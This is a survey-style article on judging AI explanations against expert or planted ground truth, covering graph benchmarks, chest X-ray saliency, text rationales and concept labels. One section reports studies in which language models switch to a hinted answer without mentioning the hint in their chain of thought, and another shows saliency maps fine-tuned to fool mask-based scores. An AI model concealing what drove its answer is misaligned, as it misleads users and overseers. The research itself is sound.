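Even a network that uses the planted motif may not need all of it. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021), Himmelhuber and colleagues studied BA-Shapes, where houses are attached to one large random graph and the network predicts each node's position, such as roof, shoulder or floor. A shoulder belongs to both the triangle and the square, and they found that either shape alone predicted the shoulder nodes about as well as the whole house did. An explanation that consists of the triangle may therefore be complete, but a benchmark that expects all six of the house's edges will count three as missing. They propose searching for the motifs that matter instead of assuming that the planted one does.

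This is one of the faults that Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) found in motif benchmarks in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. According to the summary in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, their list also includes badly trained networks and networks that give one class as a default answer. Müller and colleagues later observed a default answer directly. The rules of their readable network on BA2Motif amounted to "house" and "not house", so they did not use the ring, which is the official explanation for class 0. On another benchmark, Tree-Cycle, the network has to find the nodes that belong to rings attached to a tree. Their model did this by detecting nodes with two edges, which are common in a ring and rare in a tree that keeps splitting in two.

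Motif benchmarks can also be too easy. *GraphFramEx* (2022) calls the common synthetic ones inadequate and reports that simple techniques such as personalised PageRank do best on them. PageRank ranks nodes by the links between them without using the trained network, so its scores can't reflect faithfulness. It does well because the motifs stand out in the graph.

### Benchmarks built to avoid the problem

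Faber and colleagues kept using planted answers because they thought removal tests, which fail when a graph contains redundant evidence, were worse. They designed three new datasets, named "infection", "community" and "saturation" in the code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. The saturation dataset tests negative evidence, meaning parts of the graph that count against a class.

In the infection dataset, some nodes are infected and the network predicts how many steps each node is from the nearest infection. The correct explanation is the shortest path between them. A network is less able to predict the label without this path than without a house, because a GNN passes information along edges and can only learn about an infection through some path. But a node may have two equally short paths, and a network needs only one of them. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*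 (2025) therefore kept only nodes with a single correct path. It also left out nodes five or more steps away, which have no correct explanation because their label depends on there being no infection nearby. This problem also affects the nodes it kept, to a lesser extent, because a label of "three steps away" also means that nothing within two steps is infected, and the path doesn't include this.

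The same work found that, on the negative-evidence dataset, GNNExplainer keeps the evidence for a class but treats the evidence against it like irrelevant edges. A house benchmark could easily miss this fault.

Another approach is to add evidence and check that it changes the prediction. In *BAGEL*, Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) add edges from misclassified nodes to training nodes with the right label, then retrain the network. If the network now classifies a node correctly, an explanation for that node should include the added edges. The corrected prediction is evidence that the network uses these edges, though retraining could have changed it for another reason.

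*A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the group behind the degree rule, builds benchmarks from real molecules. It uses Weisfeiler–Leman colouring, which starts each atom with a colour for its element and recolours it each round based on its neighbours' colours. A standard GNN cannot distinguish two atoms that have the same colour after as many rounds as the GNN has layers. The method looks for groups of molecules in which some colour separates the classes, and marks the atoms around it as the explanation. It has produced 15 datasets from 11 existing collections, and the accompanying code can generate more than 2,000 others.

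This ensures that a GNN can learn the marked pattern, which an expert's annotation may not do. The GNN still may not learn it, because molecules chosen for one difference may also differ in others, such as size or number of rings. The paper calls its masks "proxy" ground truths. It says the usual procedure is to train a network to high accuracy before scoring its explanations, but GESN reached high accuracy on BA2Motif and its maps still scored only 0.77 against the house motif.

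## What do expert and object masks on images leave out?

Anyone can count the edges in an artificial graph and discover a second rule that solves the task. Medical benchmarks rely on experts to mark where the evidence is, because nobody can list the rules that would solve a task like reading a chest X-ray.

### Radiologists and saliency maps

One such benchmark, CheXlocalize (2022), covers ten findings on chest X-rays, including an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), a partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) and lung tissue filled with fluid instead of air (consolidation). Two radiologists outlined every finding in 668 test images from 500 patients. Three others, who also knew which findings were present, outlined them separately and picked the most representative point of each. Their agreement with the first two was the human benchmark for saliency methods.

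The CheXlocalize team trained networks on CheXpert, about 224,000 chest X-rays with labels but no outlines, and drew maps with seven saliency methods. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121, a common image network, did best overall. The team scored its maps by IoU and by hit rate, the same measure as the pointing game. On average, the maps scored 24% worse than the radiologists on IoU and 29% worse on hit rate. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76% and 66%. For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the network's predictions were excellent, with an AUROC of 0.97, but the highest point of the map lay on a device in only 36% of the images.

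Part of the gap comes from low resolution. Grad-CAM produces a 14 by 14 grid, which the team enlarged to images about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covers a square roughly 140 pixels wide. As expected with such a coarse grid, the maps did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

The radiologists also disagreed with each other. For each finding, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, list the human hit rate, which is how often a radiologist's chosen point fell inside the other radiologists' outline. The rate was 97% for cardiomegaly but only 51% for consolidation. On consolidation, the Grad-CAM maps had more than twice the radiologists' IoU. A low score is less informative for a finding like this, because a second expert would also score low.

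The CheXlocalize team concluded that saliency methods are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. They also acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether the maps, the networks or both were at fault.

An incomplete outline could also be at fault, as with the badminton racket. Wienholt and colleagues mention that congestion in the lungs often occurs with an enlarged heart. It would therefore be medically sound for a network to use the heart as evidence of congestion, but an outline of the fluid in the lungs would exclude the heart.

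### Pushing the map in and out of the mask

Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, replied that benchmarks like this mainly measure the model. To demonstrate this, they trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert and then fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it a little further, with an additional objective. If $g(f,x)$ is the Grad-CAM map of network $f$ for image $x$, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $M(x)$ is the radiologists' mask, the fine-tuning minimised

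$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x} \lVert g(f,x) - M(x) \rVert^2,$$

with $\alpha = 1$. The second term penalises any difference between the map and the mask. For another version of the network, they replaced the mask with its inverse, $1 - M(x)$, which pushes the map out of the marked region. They fine-tuned on the 668 CheXlocalize test images and scored the networks on 234 others.

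| Finding | Network | AUC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | Original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| | Map pushed into the mask | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | Map pushed out of the mask | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | Map pushed into the mask | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | Map pushed out of the mask | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The AUC is the AUROC of the network's predictions. An enlarged cardiomediastinum is a widening of the central part of the chest, which contains the heart and large vessels. For this finding, Grad-CAM would look nearly as good as a radiologist if tested on the second network and useless if tested on the third, even though the masks and the networks' AUC are the same.

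The hit rate therefore depends on the network as well as the explanation method. Wienholt and colleagues applied three methods to one network and got mean hit rates of 0.38 for Grad-CAM, 0.33 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.30 for Eigen-CAM. The score describes the combination of network and method, which Baniecki and colleagues call a model–explanation pipeline.

What the fine-tuning changed is harder to determine. The networks may have learned to use different parts of the X-ray, in which case the maps correctly showed a change in reasoning. Or the networks may have used the same evidence as before, and only the maps changed. Grad-CAM weights the features in a late layer of the network by their effect on the class score and adds them up in each cell of the grid. In a deep network, each cell receives information from far beyond its own part of the image. A network could therefore use evidence from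 one part of the image and store the result in a cell elsewhere, much as a hub in a graph network holds information about its neighbours.

Covering the marked region and checking how much each network's prediction changed would help distinguish these possibilities, but Baniecki and colleagues didn't report such a test. They noted that earlier researchers had also altered explanations without reducing accuracy, which is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

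AUC for enlarged cardiomediastinum rose by 0.04 in both fine-tuned networks, so fine-tuning did change the predictions. This may be because 45% of the fine-tuning images showed this finding, compared with about 3% of the original training images. Baniecki and colleagues trained each network only once, so the table doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

The Grad-CAM result was a favourable case, and scores from other saliency methods were harder to change. In a larger experiment, Baniecki and colleagues tried four methods on three kinds of network, with and without pretraining on other medical images. The difference in mass accuracy between a network whose saliency was pushed into the masks and one whose saliency was pushed out was below 0.1 in 20 of the 23 combinations they scored. Some networks also lost a lot of classification accuracy. With integrated gradients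 on a DenseNet without pretraining, for example, the AUROC was 0.76 for the network pushed into the masks and 0.61 for the one pushed out.

Researchers also fine-tune maps for constructive reasons. Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2023), in *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation*, recorded where radiologists looked while dictating their reports and used this to teach a network where abnormalities were. They report that the network became more interpretable, meaning that it located abnormalities better, with no effect on its classification of whole images. Here too, the network may have started to use the regions where radiologists look, or only to highlight them.

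### A map that adds up to the prediction

Wienholt and colleagues avoided most of this uncertainty by building a network that can't move information around the image. MedicalPatchNet cuts an X-ray into 64 square patches and scores each patch separately. If $z_i$ is the score of patch $i$ for some finding, the score for the whole image is the average,

$$Z = \frac{1}{64} \sum_{i=1}^{64} z_i,$$

and the predicted probability depends only on $Z$. Each patch contributes exactly $z_i/64$, so nobody has to estimate its share afterwards. On the ten CheXlocalize findings, the network classified about as well as an ordinary one of the same type, with a mean AUROC of 0.907 against 0.908.

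Its maps reached a mean hit rate of 0.485, better than the 0.376 of Grad-CAM on the ordinary network but far below the radiologists' 0.814. If unfaithful maps were the main reason for low scores on CheXlocalize, a map built from the prediction itself should have come closer to the human benchmark. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences between the evidence the network uses and the outlined regions.

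Two details weaken this inference. A patch is an eighth of the image wide, so its highest point can miss a thin or small outline even if the patch contains the finding. Wienholt and colleagues also smooth the maps by shifting the image several times and averaging the results, so a smoothed map no longer adds up exactly to one prediction. They scored one version with the raw patch scores and another with those scores multiplied by the predicted probability. Multiplying a whole map by one positive number can't move its highest point, so any large difference between the versions presumably comes from the averaging, where each shifted copy has its own probability. The difference was large for cardiomegaly, with hit rates of 0.27 for the raw scores and 0.46 for the multiplied scores.

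Cardiomegaly also shows that a network and a radiologist can mark different regions and both be right. Wienholt and colleagues explain that radiologists naturally outline the whole heart, while saliency methods usually highlight only the edges that best distinguish an enlarged heart from a normal one. The edges are sensible evidence because their positions determine how large the heart looks. But a saliency map of the edges covers little of the outlined area, and its highest point can easily fall just outside the outline.

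### Evidence outside the tumour

Cancer research has clearer examples of useful evidence outside the region experts would mark. Pathologists grade breast cancer by three features of the epithelial cells that form the tumour, using a scheme that dates back to 1928. *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival* (Beck, Sangoi and colleagues, 2011) tested whether other parts of the tissue also carry information. The researchers' program, C-Path, measured 6,642 features of the epithelium and of the stroma, the supporting tissue around the tumour cells. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict whether a patient would survive for five years.

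Beck and colleagues built the model on 248 patients from a Dutch hospital, and its scores were also associated with survival in 286 patients from Vancouver. When they refitted it on resampled Dutch data, eleven features had weights reliably different from zero. Eight described the epithelium and three the stroma, and the stromal features had the stronger association with survival. The model is a logistic regression, so its weights show which features it uses without a saliency map. A benchmark that marked only the epithelial cells would count this model's use of the stroma as an error.

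The result depended on an earlier step, in which a separate classifier divided the tissue into epithelium and stroma. Beck and colleagues trained this classifier on images from both hospitals, but excluded the Vancouver patients whose images they used from the survival analysis. When they trained it on the Dutch images alone, the final model's separation of the Vancouver patients by survival was no longer statistically significant. They took this to mean that the classifier needs varied training images. So the evidence that the stroma matters is good, but the program didn't transfer easily to a hospital whose images weren't used in training.

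Courtiol, Maussion and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in *Deep learning-based classification of mesothelioma improves prediction of patient outcome*, using a neural network for which nobody chose the features. The network, MesoNet, predicts how long patients with mesothelioma, a cancer that usually starts in the lining of the lungs, will survive. It learned from images of whole tissue slides on which no pathologist had marked any regions, and Courtiol and colleagues validated it on an independent group of patients. The regions that contributed to its predictions were mainly in the stroma and showed features such as inflammation. A faithful map of this network would therefore score badly against an outline of the tumour cells.

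Later research supports the idea that the stroma carries information. *Reactive Stroma as a Transversal Prognostic Biomarker for Metastasis in Breast Cancer* found that reactive stroma predicts whether breast cancer spreads, regardless of its molecular subtype, though this still needs to be confirmed in patients followed from the start. Evidence can be even further from the tumour. *Contralateral parenchymal enhancement on MRI is associated with tumor proteasome pathway* links survival in one type of early breast cancer to how tissue in the opposite breast looks on MRI, and a mask of the tumour would exclude that tissue.

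All of these cancer studies concern whether the patient survives or the cancer spreads, which depends on much more than what the tumour looks like. They show that a benchmark maker can't assume that the evidence for a medical prediction lies inside the diseased area. It doesn't follow that the CheXlocalize outlines are often incomplete, because an outline is a more reasonable standard for a label such as "pleural effusion", which names something visible in a particular place.

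### When the outside evidence is a shortcut

X-ray networks also use evidence outside the lungs that has no medical value. Wienholt and colleagues describe earlier work in which a pneumonia network sometimes relied on laterality markers, the "L" and "R" labels that show the patient's left and right sides. Some networks trained to detect COVID-19 used the same markers or the brightness of the image borders. These features reflect how staff took and processed the image, so a network that relies on them may fail at a hospital that does this differently.

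A model can also use a treatment as a shortcut. In one X-ray, Wienholt and colleagues' networks wrongly detected a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. The maps from all four methods they compared highlighted a chest tube, which doctors use to drain such air. The maps were useful because they highlighted the tube instead of the lung, which revealed the mistake. In CheXlocalize, radiologists also outlined chest tubes under the label "support devices", so attribution on the tube would count as correct for that label and as an error for "pneumothorax".

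Masks on everyday photographs have the same limitation. *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, by Somani and Prasad, describes some maps that highlight a perch or the foliage behind a bird instead of the bird, and others that highlight the darkened edges of a photograph. Foliage may help a classifier identify a species by its habitat, but darkened edges carry information only about the photograph. A mask of the bird excludes both, so separating valid evidence from shortcuts requires other tests, such as testing an X-ray network on images from another hospital.

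### The same object, a different mask

Even when evaluators agree on which object matters, they still have to choose how to mark it and how to measure the overlap. Somani and Prasad compared saliency methods on one network, ResNet-50, using IoU and a separate localisation accuracy score. On underwater photographs, Grad-CAM had an IoU of 0.55, while KernelSHAP, a method that hides regions of the image in many combinations, had 0.29. Their localisation accuracy was almost the same (0.89 and 0.90). On bird photographs, integrated gradients had a higher IoU than LIME (0.66 to 0.48) but a lower localisation accuracy (0.81 to 0.86).

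They also found a simple way to produce better outlines by combining several saliency maps and giving the result to SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model, as a rough guide to the object's location. SAM2 then outlined the whole object. On a standard set of photographs, these outlines reached a mean IoU of 78.4%, close to the 79.4% of a network trained on complete outlines. Somani and Prasad attribute this to SAM2's ability to correct the maps. As an explanation, such an outline would resemble map B of the badminton racket. It would fit the mask well because a separate program can recognize the shapes of objects, but it would do little to explain why the classifier chose its label.

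Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, studied these choices on brain MRI slices, chest CT scans and two sets of artificial shapes. They made four masks from each marked region: the region itself, its boundary, a box around it and a small point marker. They scored four saliency methods with IoU, the pointing game, mass accuracy and the Hausdorff distance, which is based on how far apart the map and the mask are. They computed each score in a soft version, which uses the attribution values, and a hard version, which keeps only the highest values and treats them all alike.

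The table gives the results for chest CT with hard scoring, where the evaluators kept the top 10% of the map. Each number is the average of the four measures, standardised so that 0 is the average of the four methods and higher is better.

| Method | Region | Boundary | Box | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.03 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.26 | −0.09 | −0.29 | −0.02 |
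| Grad-CAM | −0.37 | −0.12 | −0.87 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.40 | −0.63 | 0.35 | −0.68 |

Grad-CAM ranks last when the mask is a box and first when it is a point, although the maps and the marked lesions are the same. Integrated gradients ranks second with a box and last with every other mask. Only 50 of the test scans had annotations, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The choice between soft and hard scoring can also change which method scores higher. On the brain scans, with the region as the mask, Guided Grad-CAM scored 1.23 and Grad-CAM 0.14 under soft scoring, but under hard scoring Grad-CAM scored 1.21 and Guided Grad-CAM 0.29. Karagoz and colleagues also varied the share of the map they kept from 1% to 100%. This hardly affected the pointing game, which uses only the map's highest point, and changed the Hausdorff distance the most. But the CheXlocalize team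 tried two ways of setting the threshold and found no significant difference in how the maps compared with the radiologists.

The choice of which images to count can also change which method scores higher. Wienholt and colleagues found that MedicalPatchNet had the best mean IoU, 0.069 against 0.054 for Grad-CAM++, when they included false alarms and missed findings. When they counted only correctly detected findings, Grad-CAM++ scored higher, with 0.238 against 0.168. The first calculation penalises a map for highlighting something when the finding is absent, which is useful to a clinic but mixes the network's classification errors into the score for its explanations.

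Karagoz and colleagues recommend matching the mask and the measure to the kind of map each method produces, for example by scoring compact maps against regions and scattered ones against points or boundaries. This would make each method's scores easier to interpret but harder to compare with those of other methods, since each method would be scored on the test that suits it best. The medical finding is a better guide to the mask's shape than the type of map. The evidence for an enlarged heart lies along its borders, so a boundary mask is medically justified regardless of which saliency method scores best against it.

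## What happens when people mark the evidence in a text?

A text is already divided into words, so annotators don't have to choose between an outline, a box and a point, but they still have to decide how many words to mark. Researchers who work on language call the words that a person highlights to justify a label a *human rationale*, and they score saliency maps against it.

### Enough evidence or all of it

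The practice goes back to *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007), in which Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko tried to train classifiers on fewer examples. One of them highlighted passages in 1,800 film reviews, and these highlights raised a classifier's accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Because the highlights only had to help the classifier learn, the guidelines asked annotators to mark "enough rationales to provide convincing support", told them not to go out of their way to mark everything, and let them skim the plot summary.

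An invented review shows how this affects the score of an explanation.

| Sentence | Words | Annotator marked it | Model relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plot follows two brothers who inherit a lighthouse. | 9 | no | no |
| The acting is superb. | 4 | yes | yes |
| I laughed from start to finish. | 6 | yes | no |
| The ending drags a little. | 5 | no | no |
| I have already bought tickets to see it again. | 9 | no | yes |

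The annotator stopped after marking two sentences, because they are enough to justify the label "positive". The last sentence is a valid unannotated feature, since people rarely pay twice for a film they disliked. A faithful map highlights the 13 words that the model relies on. *Token precision* is the share of highlighted words that the annotator marked, and *token recall* is the share of marked words that the map highlights:

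$$\text{precision} = \frac{4}{4+9} = 0.31, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{4}{4+6} = 0.40.$$

Token F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.35. If the annotator had marked all the evidence for "positive", precision would be 1.00, recall 13/19 (0.68) and F1 0.81. Marking all the evidence therefore removes the penalty for using the last sentence, but a model that uses only part of the evidence still gets lower recall.

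People differ a great deal in how much evidence they consider enough. Four annotators in the study by Zaidan and colleagues highlighted between 5 and 11 passages per review on average. The least thorough annotator marked 40% of the passages that the most thorough one chose. If someone treated the most thorough annotator's highlights as an explanation and scored them against the least thorough annotator's, their precision would be about 40%, counting passages instead of words.

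When Zaidan and colleagues deleted the highlighted passages from the training reviews, the classifier did much worse, which suggests the highlights covered most of the useful evidence. But the unmarked text also helped the classifier learn.

### Seven datasets in one benchmark

Much of current practice comes from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark that combined seven text datasets with human rationales. A rationale can justify a label without including all the evidence, so *ERASER* added new, exhaustive marks for some documents.

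| Dataset | Task | Exhaustive rationales |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Check a claim against a text | More or less, in the original data |
| MultiRC | Judge answers to questions about a passage | More or less, in the original data |
| CoS-E | Answer common-sense questions | More or less, in the original data |
| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | More or less, in the original data |
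| Movie Reviews | Tell positive reviews from negative ones | Collected for all 200 test reviews |
| Evidence Inference | Find a treatment's effect in a trial report | Collected for 125 documents |
| BoolQ | Answer yes/no questions from Wikipedia | Collected for 199 test documents |

The new marks were slow to make. Medical professionals needed an average of 31 minutes for each trial report, and only one of them marked each report. The new marks also covered much more text. In validation data, ordinary rationales made up 7.45% of a film review and exhaustive ones 19.10%. For trial reports, the figures were 1.38% and 4.47%. The two kinds of marks come from different samples of documents, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the ordinary rationales left out more than half of the evidence.

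The highlights in e-SNLI are less complete than "more or less" exhaustive suggests. Its "neutral" label means that the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it, so judging it requires reading both. For this label, however, the rules allowed annotators to highlight words only in the second sentence. If a model compares the two sentences, a faithful saliency map would lose precision for every word it highlighted in the first.

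People may not mark all the evidence in a text even when asked to. In *Explaining Why*, Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022) had 332 people mark the same ten film reviews. Some instructions asked for the most important words and phrases and others for "ALL" of them, but the amount people marked didn't differ significantly. The interface mattered more, with the median participant marking 14.2% of the words when they could drag across a phrase and 5.7% when they had to click each word.

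### Scoring agreement and faithfulness separately

ERASER measures agreement with human rationales using token F1 and a version of intersection over union (IoU) that counts a highlighted passage as correct if it overlaps a marked one by more than half. For maps that give words graded scores, it uses the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when marked words rank above unmarked ones.

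Two other tests measure faithfulness without using the human marks. Let $m(x)$ be the model's probability for the label it predicted from text $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r).$$

Suppose the model is 95% sure that the invented review is positive. Comprehensiveness measures how far that confidence drops when the highlighted words are removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency measures how far it drops when the model sees only those words, so a low value is good.

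| Highlighted words | Without them | Only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful map | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Annotator's rationale | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The annotator's own rationale would get a perfect agreement score but does worse on both faithfulness tests. For graded maps, ERASER repeats each test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averages the results.

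DeYoung and colleagues found a similar conflict in real film reviews. They compared three methods on one network: the gradient, LIME, and attention (the weights the network uses to combine information from different words).

| Method | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
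| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME's scores matched the evidence people marked only slightly better than random scores did, yet LIME did best on both faithfulness tests. Those tests may have favored LIME because, like them, it works by removing words. Different faithfulness tests can also conflict with each other. On FEVER and e-SNLI, LIME came first on all three measures, so agreement with people and faithfulness don't always conflict.

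ERASER also includes models that select some of the words and then predict from those alone. DeYoung and colleagues consider such selections faithful by construction and score only their agreement with people. On film reviews, one model trained without human rationales classified with an F1 of 0.92, but its selections had a token F1 of only 0.32. If the selections are faithful, the low score reflects the model's choice of evidence. But they may not be faithful, because a model can learn to signal its answer through the words it selects. The graph networks of Azzolin and colleagues did this with a single green or violet node.

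### When annotators disagree

People who agree on a label often disagree about the evidence for it. Sullivan and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Alpha for the labels was at least 0.8 on every review and exactly 1 on six of the ten, but it averaged only around 0.3 for the rationales. ERASER reported a higher figure for film reviews, 0.71 on a related measure, but it compared each annotator with a majority vote that included their own marks.

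The instructions given to annotators can also change which explanation method ranks best. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, gave crowdworkers several versions of the same task on 100 short film reviews. Workers who saw examples with long highlighted phrases marked 45% of the words. Workers told to mark only words whose removal would make them less confident in the label marked 21%. For the same model and reviews, integrated gradients ranked third of five methods against the longer rationales and first against the shorter ones.

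Researchers usually handle disagreement by keeping only the words that most annotators marked. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, studied alternatives on hate speech, where people often disagree about the label too. They used about 20,000 English social media posts, each marked by three annotators, and about 7,000 Portuguese comments on Brazilian politicians, each marked by two experts. Agreement on which words to mark was 0.49 for the English posts and 0.62 for the Portuguese comments.

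The models were trained on several kinds of rationale. A *hard* rationale contains the words most annotators marked, a *union* rationale contains every word any annotator marked, and a *soft* rationale gives each word a value based on how many annotators marked it. The scores can also be hard, like token F1 and IoU, or soft, like AUPRC.

One English post insults supporters of immigration. Two annotators called it hate speech and one called it offensive. Together they marked nine words, but at least two of them agreed on only six. A model trained on hard rationales highlighted exactly those six and classified the post as hate speech. A model trained on soft rationales highlighted all nine and classified it as offensive. The second model's token precision is 0.67 against the majority rationale and 1.00 against the union. One of the three disputed words is "idiot", which only the annotator who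 chose "offensive" marked. A majority vote removes this word, although it is reasonable evidence for that label.

The choice of score can also reverse a comparison between models. For one kind of model on the English posts, training on hard and union rationales gave almost the same accuracy (70.4% and 70.3%). The model trained on union rationales did much better on the IoU-based score (0.495 against 0.141) but much worse on AUPRC (0.239 against 0.745).

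Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer rationales generally give better results, but their evidence is mixed. They found no significant difference between hard and soft scores on the English posts. On the Portuguese comments, a model trained on hard rationales agreed best with people on all three measures. A majority vote may lose less information when annotators mostly agree. They also used only one random seed, and they tested only attention-based maps, so the results may not apply to other saliency methods.

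### Written reasoning that omits a hint

Language models can also write their own explanations. A *chain of thought* is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Some researchers test these explanations by adding a hint to the question and checking whether the model mentions the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this test on three small language models and three question datasets. They first recorded the model's answer, then asked again with a hint that pointed to a different one. One hint said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was, for example, B. Another put the hinted answer in the question's metadata. The third marked it with black squares, which also marked the correct answers in the preceding worked examples. If the model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, its chain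 of thought counted as unfaithful. This happened in at least 80% of the switches for each of the three models, on every dataset and with every hint. With two larger models, the rate fell to as low as 65% on one dataset.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that many of these chains are merely incomplete, because a short text can't report everything that influenced a large network. They replaced each chain with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of the cases that counted as unfaithful under the hint test, so in those cases the model was using what it had written.

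They also sampled 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ chains mentions the hint, which they call faithful@$k$. With the professor hint, one model reached nearly 0.9 at $k=16$, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With metadata and black squares, the small models' scores barely rose. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign of incompleteness, but random variation would also produce it. If every chain has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is

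$$1 - 0.9^{16} = 0.81,$$

and a user who reads a single chain still has a 90% chance of not learning about the hint. They reply that random variation should give similar trends for every type of hint. But if the chance is 0.1% for one type, the same calculation gives only 0.016, which would look flat.

Their strongest evidence separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let $p(x,c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given question $x$ and chain $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the hint and the chain written in response to it. Averaged over questions, the effects are

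$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

For example, if the hinted answer starts at 0.10, rises to 0.35 when the hint is added to the question, and rises to 0.40 when only the chain is replaced, the direct effect is 0.25 and the indirect effect is 0.30. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on every dataset, even though the chains didn't mention the hint. So the chains weren't just justifications written after the model had settled on an answer.

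The language model that checked whether a chain mentioned the hint was unreliable. Compared with the researchers' own reading, it found only 31% of the mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. It would report about 86 mentions for every 100 real ones, so the errors nearly cancel in the overall rate. But they could inflate faithful@$k$, because one false detection among $k$ chains is enough to raise it. Zaman and Srivastava's conclusions held when they repeated the tests with dots and with unlearned reasoning steps on chains that contained none of the hint's words.

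The best defence of the hint test is that an explanation can leave out a hint's influence even when the hint affects the answer through that explanation. A hint may lead a model to write a one-sided argument for B and then answer B because of that argument. The argument affects the answer, but the reader doesn't learn that the model would have argued differently without the hint. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that unfaithful explanations can hide a model's failures and give users unjustified confidence, and omitting a hint can do both. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the test usefully measures whether a model reports a known influence, but not that it measures faithfulness as a whole.

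In the hint test, as with a saliency mask, someone decides in advance what the explanation should contain. A chain can accurately report several other influences and still fail because it omits the hint, much as the map of the invented review lost recall for leaving out a marked sentence. But the hint test doesn't penalise a chain for mentioning anything extra, whereas token precision falls with every highlighted word outside the rationale.

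More importantly, the tester has evidence that the model used the hint, because the answer changed when the hint was added. Nobody has such evidence for a human rationale unless they remove the marked words and check whether the model's output changes. Omitting the hint is therefore a real gap in an explanation, but the model may never have used the words a person marked.

Even so, a switch to the hinted answer doesn't prove that the hint's content caused it. Any change to a prompt can alter a model's answer, and on yes/no questions like those in StrategyQA, one of the datasets, any change of answer is a switch to the hinted one. Asking the same questions with an added sentence that doesn't suggest an answer would show how often the model switches without a hint.

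## What happens when concepts inside the model are scored against a fixed list?

Saliency maps and rationales point to parts of the input. Other explanations name the concepts that a model's internal signals stand for, such as "striped" or "has a red wing". Researchers often grade these explanations against a list of concepts drawn up in advance, but a model can use a concept that isn't on the list.

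### Units without a matching label

An image network consists largely of convolutional units that each respond to some pattern wherever it occurs in a picture. *Network Dissection* (2017) introduced a way to name these units. The method compares the area where a unit is active with the areas that people labelled for each concept in the Broden image collection, and computes the intersection over union (IoU) for every pair of unit and concept. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if their IoU exceeds a threshold.

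Broden combines five datasets and has 1,197 labels for colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes, according to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), so a single pixel can be "cat", "leg" and "black" at once. But no list covers everything a network might learn. If a unit responded to shuttlecocks and the list had no such label, its best match might be "white", with a very low IoU, and the unit would look meaningless. *Network Dissection* acknowledges that a unit will score badly if it matches an understandable concept that isn't on the list.

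The method is also lenient. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that a unit needed an IoU of only 0.04 to match a concept, and that even then only about a quarter of the listed concepts matched any unit. A match also doesn't show that the network uses the unit to recognise the concept. Testing that would require removing the unit and seeing what changes.

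*CoSy* (2024) points out that *Network Dissection* can only use labels from an annotated dataset. Newer methods avoid this limit by describing units in free text, so a shuttlecock unit can now get the right name. For language models, one program typically writes a description of a unit, and a second program uses it to predict when the unit will be active on new text. The score depends on whether the description predicts the unit's behaviour, which doesn't require a fixed list of labels.

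### Bird species and lookup tables

*Concept bottleneck models* (CBMs) still need a fixed list of concepts because the list is built into them. One part of a CBM scores the image on each listed concept, and another predicts the label from those scores. A user can read the scores to see why the model chose a label and correct any that look wrong.

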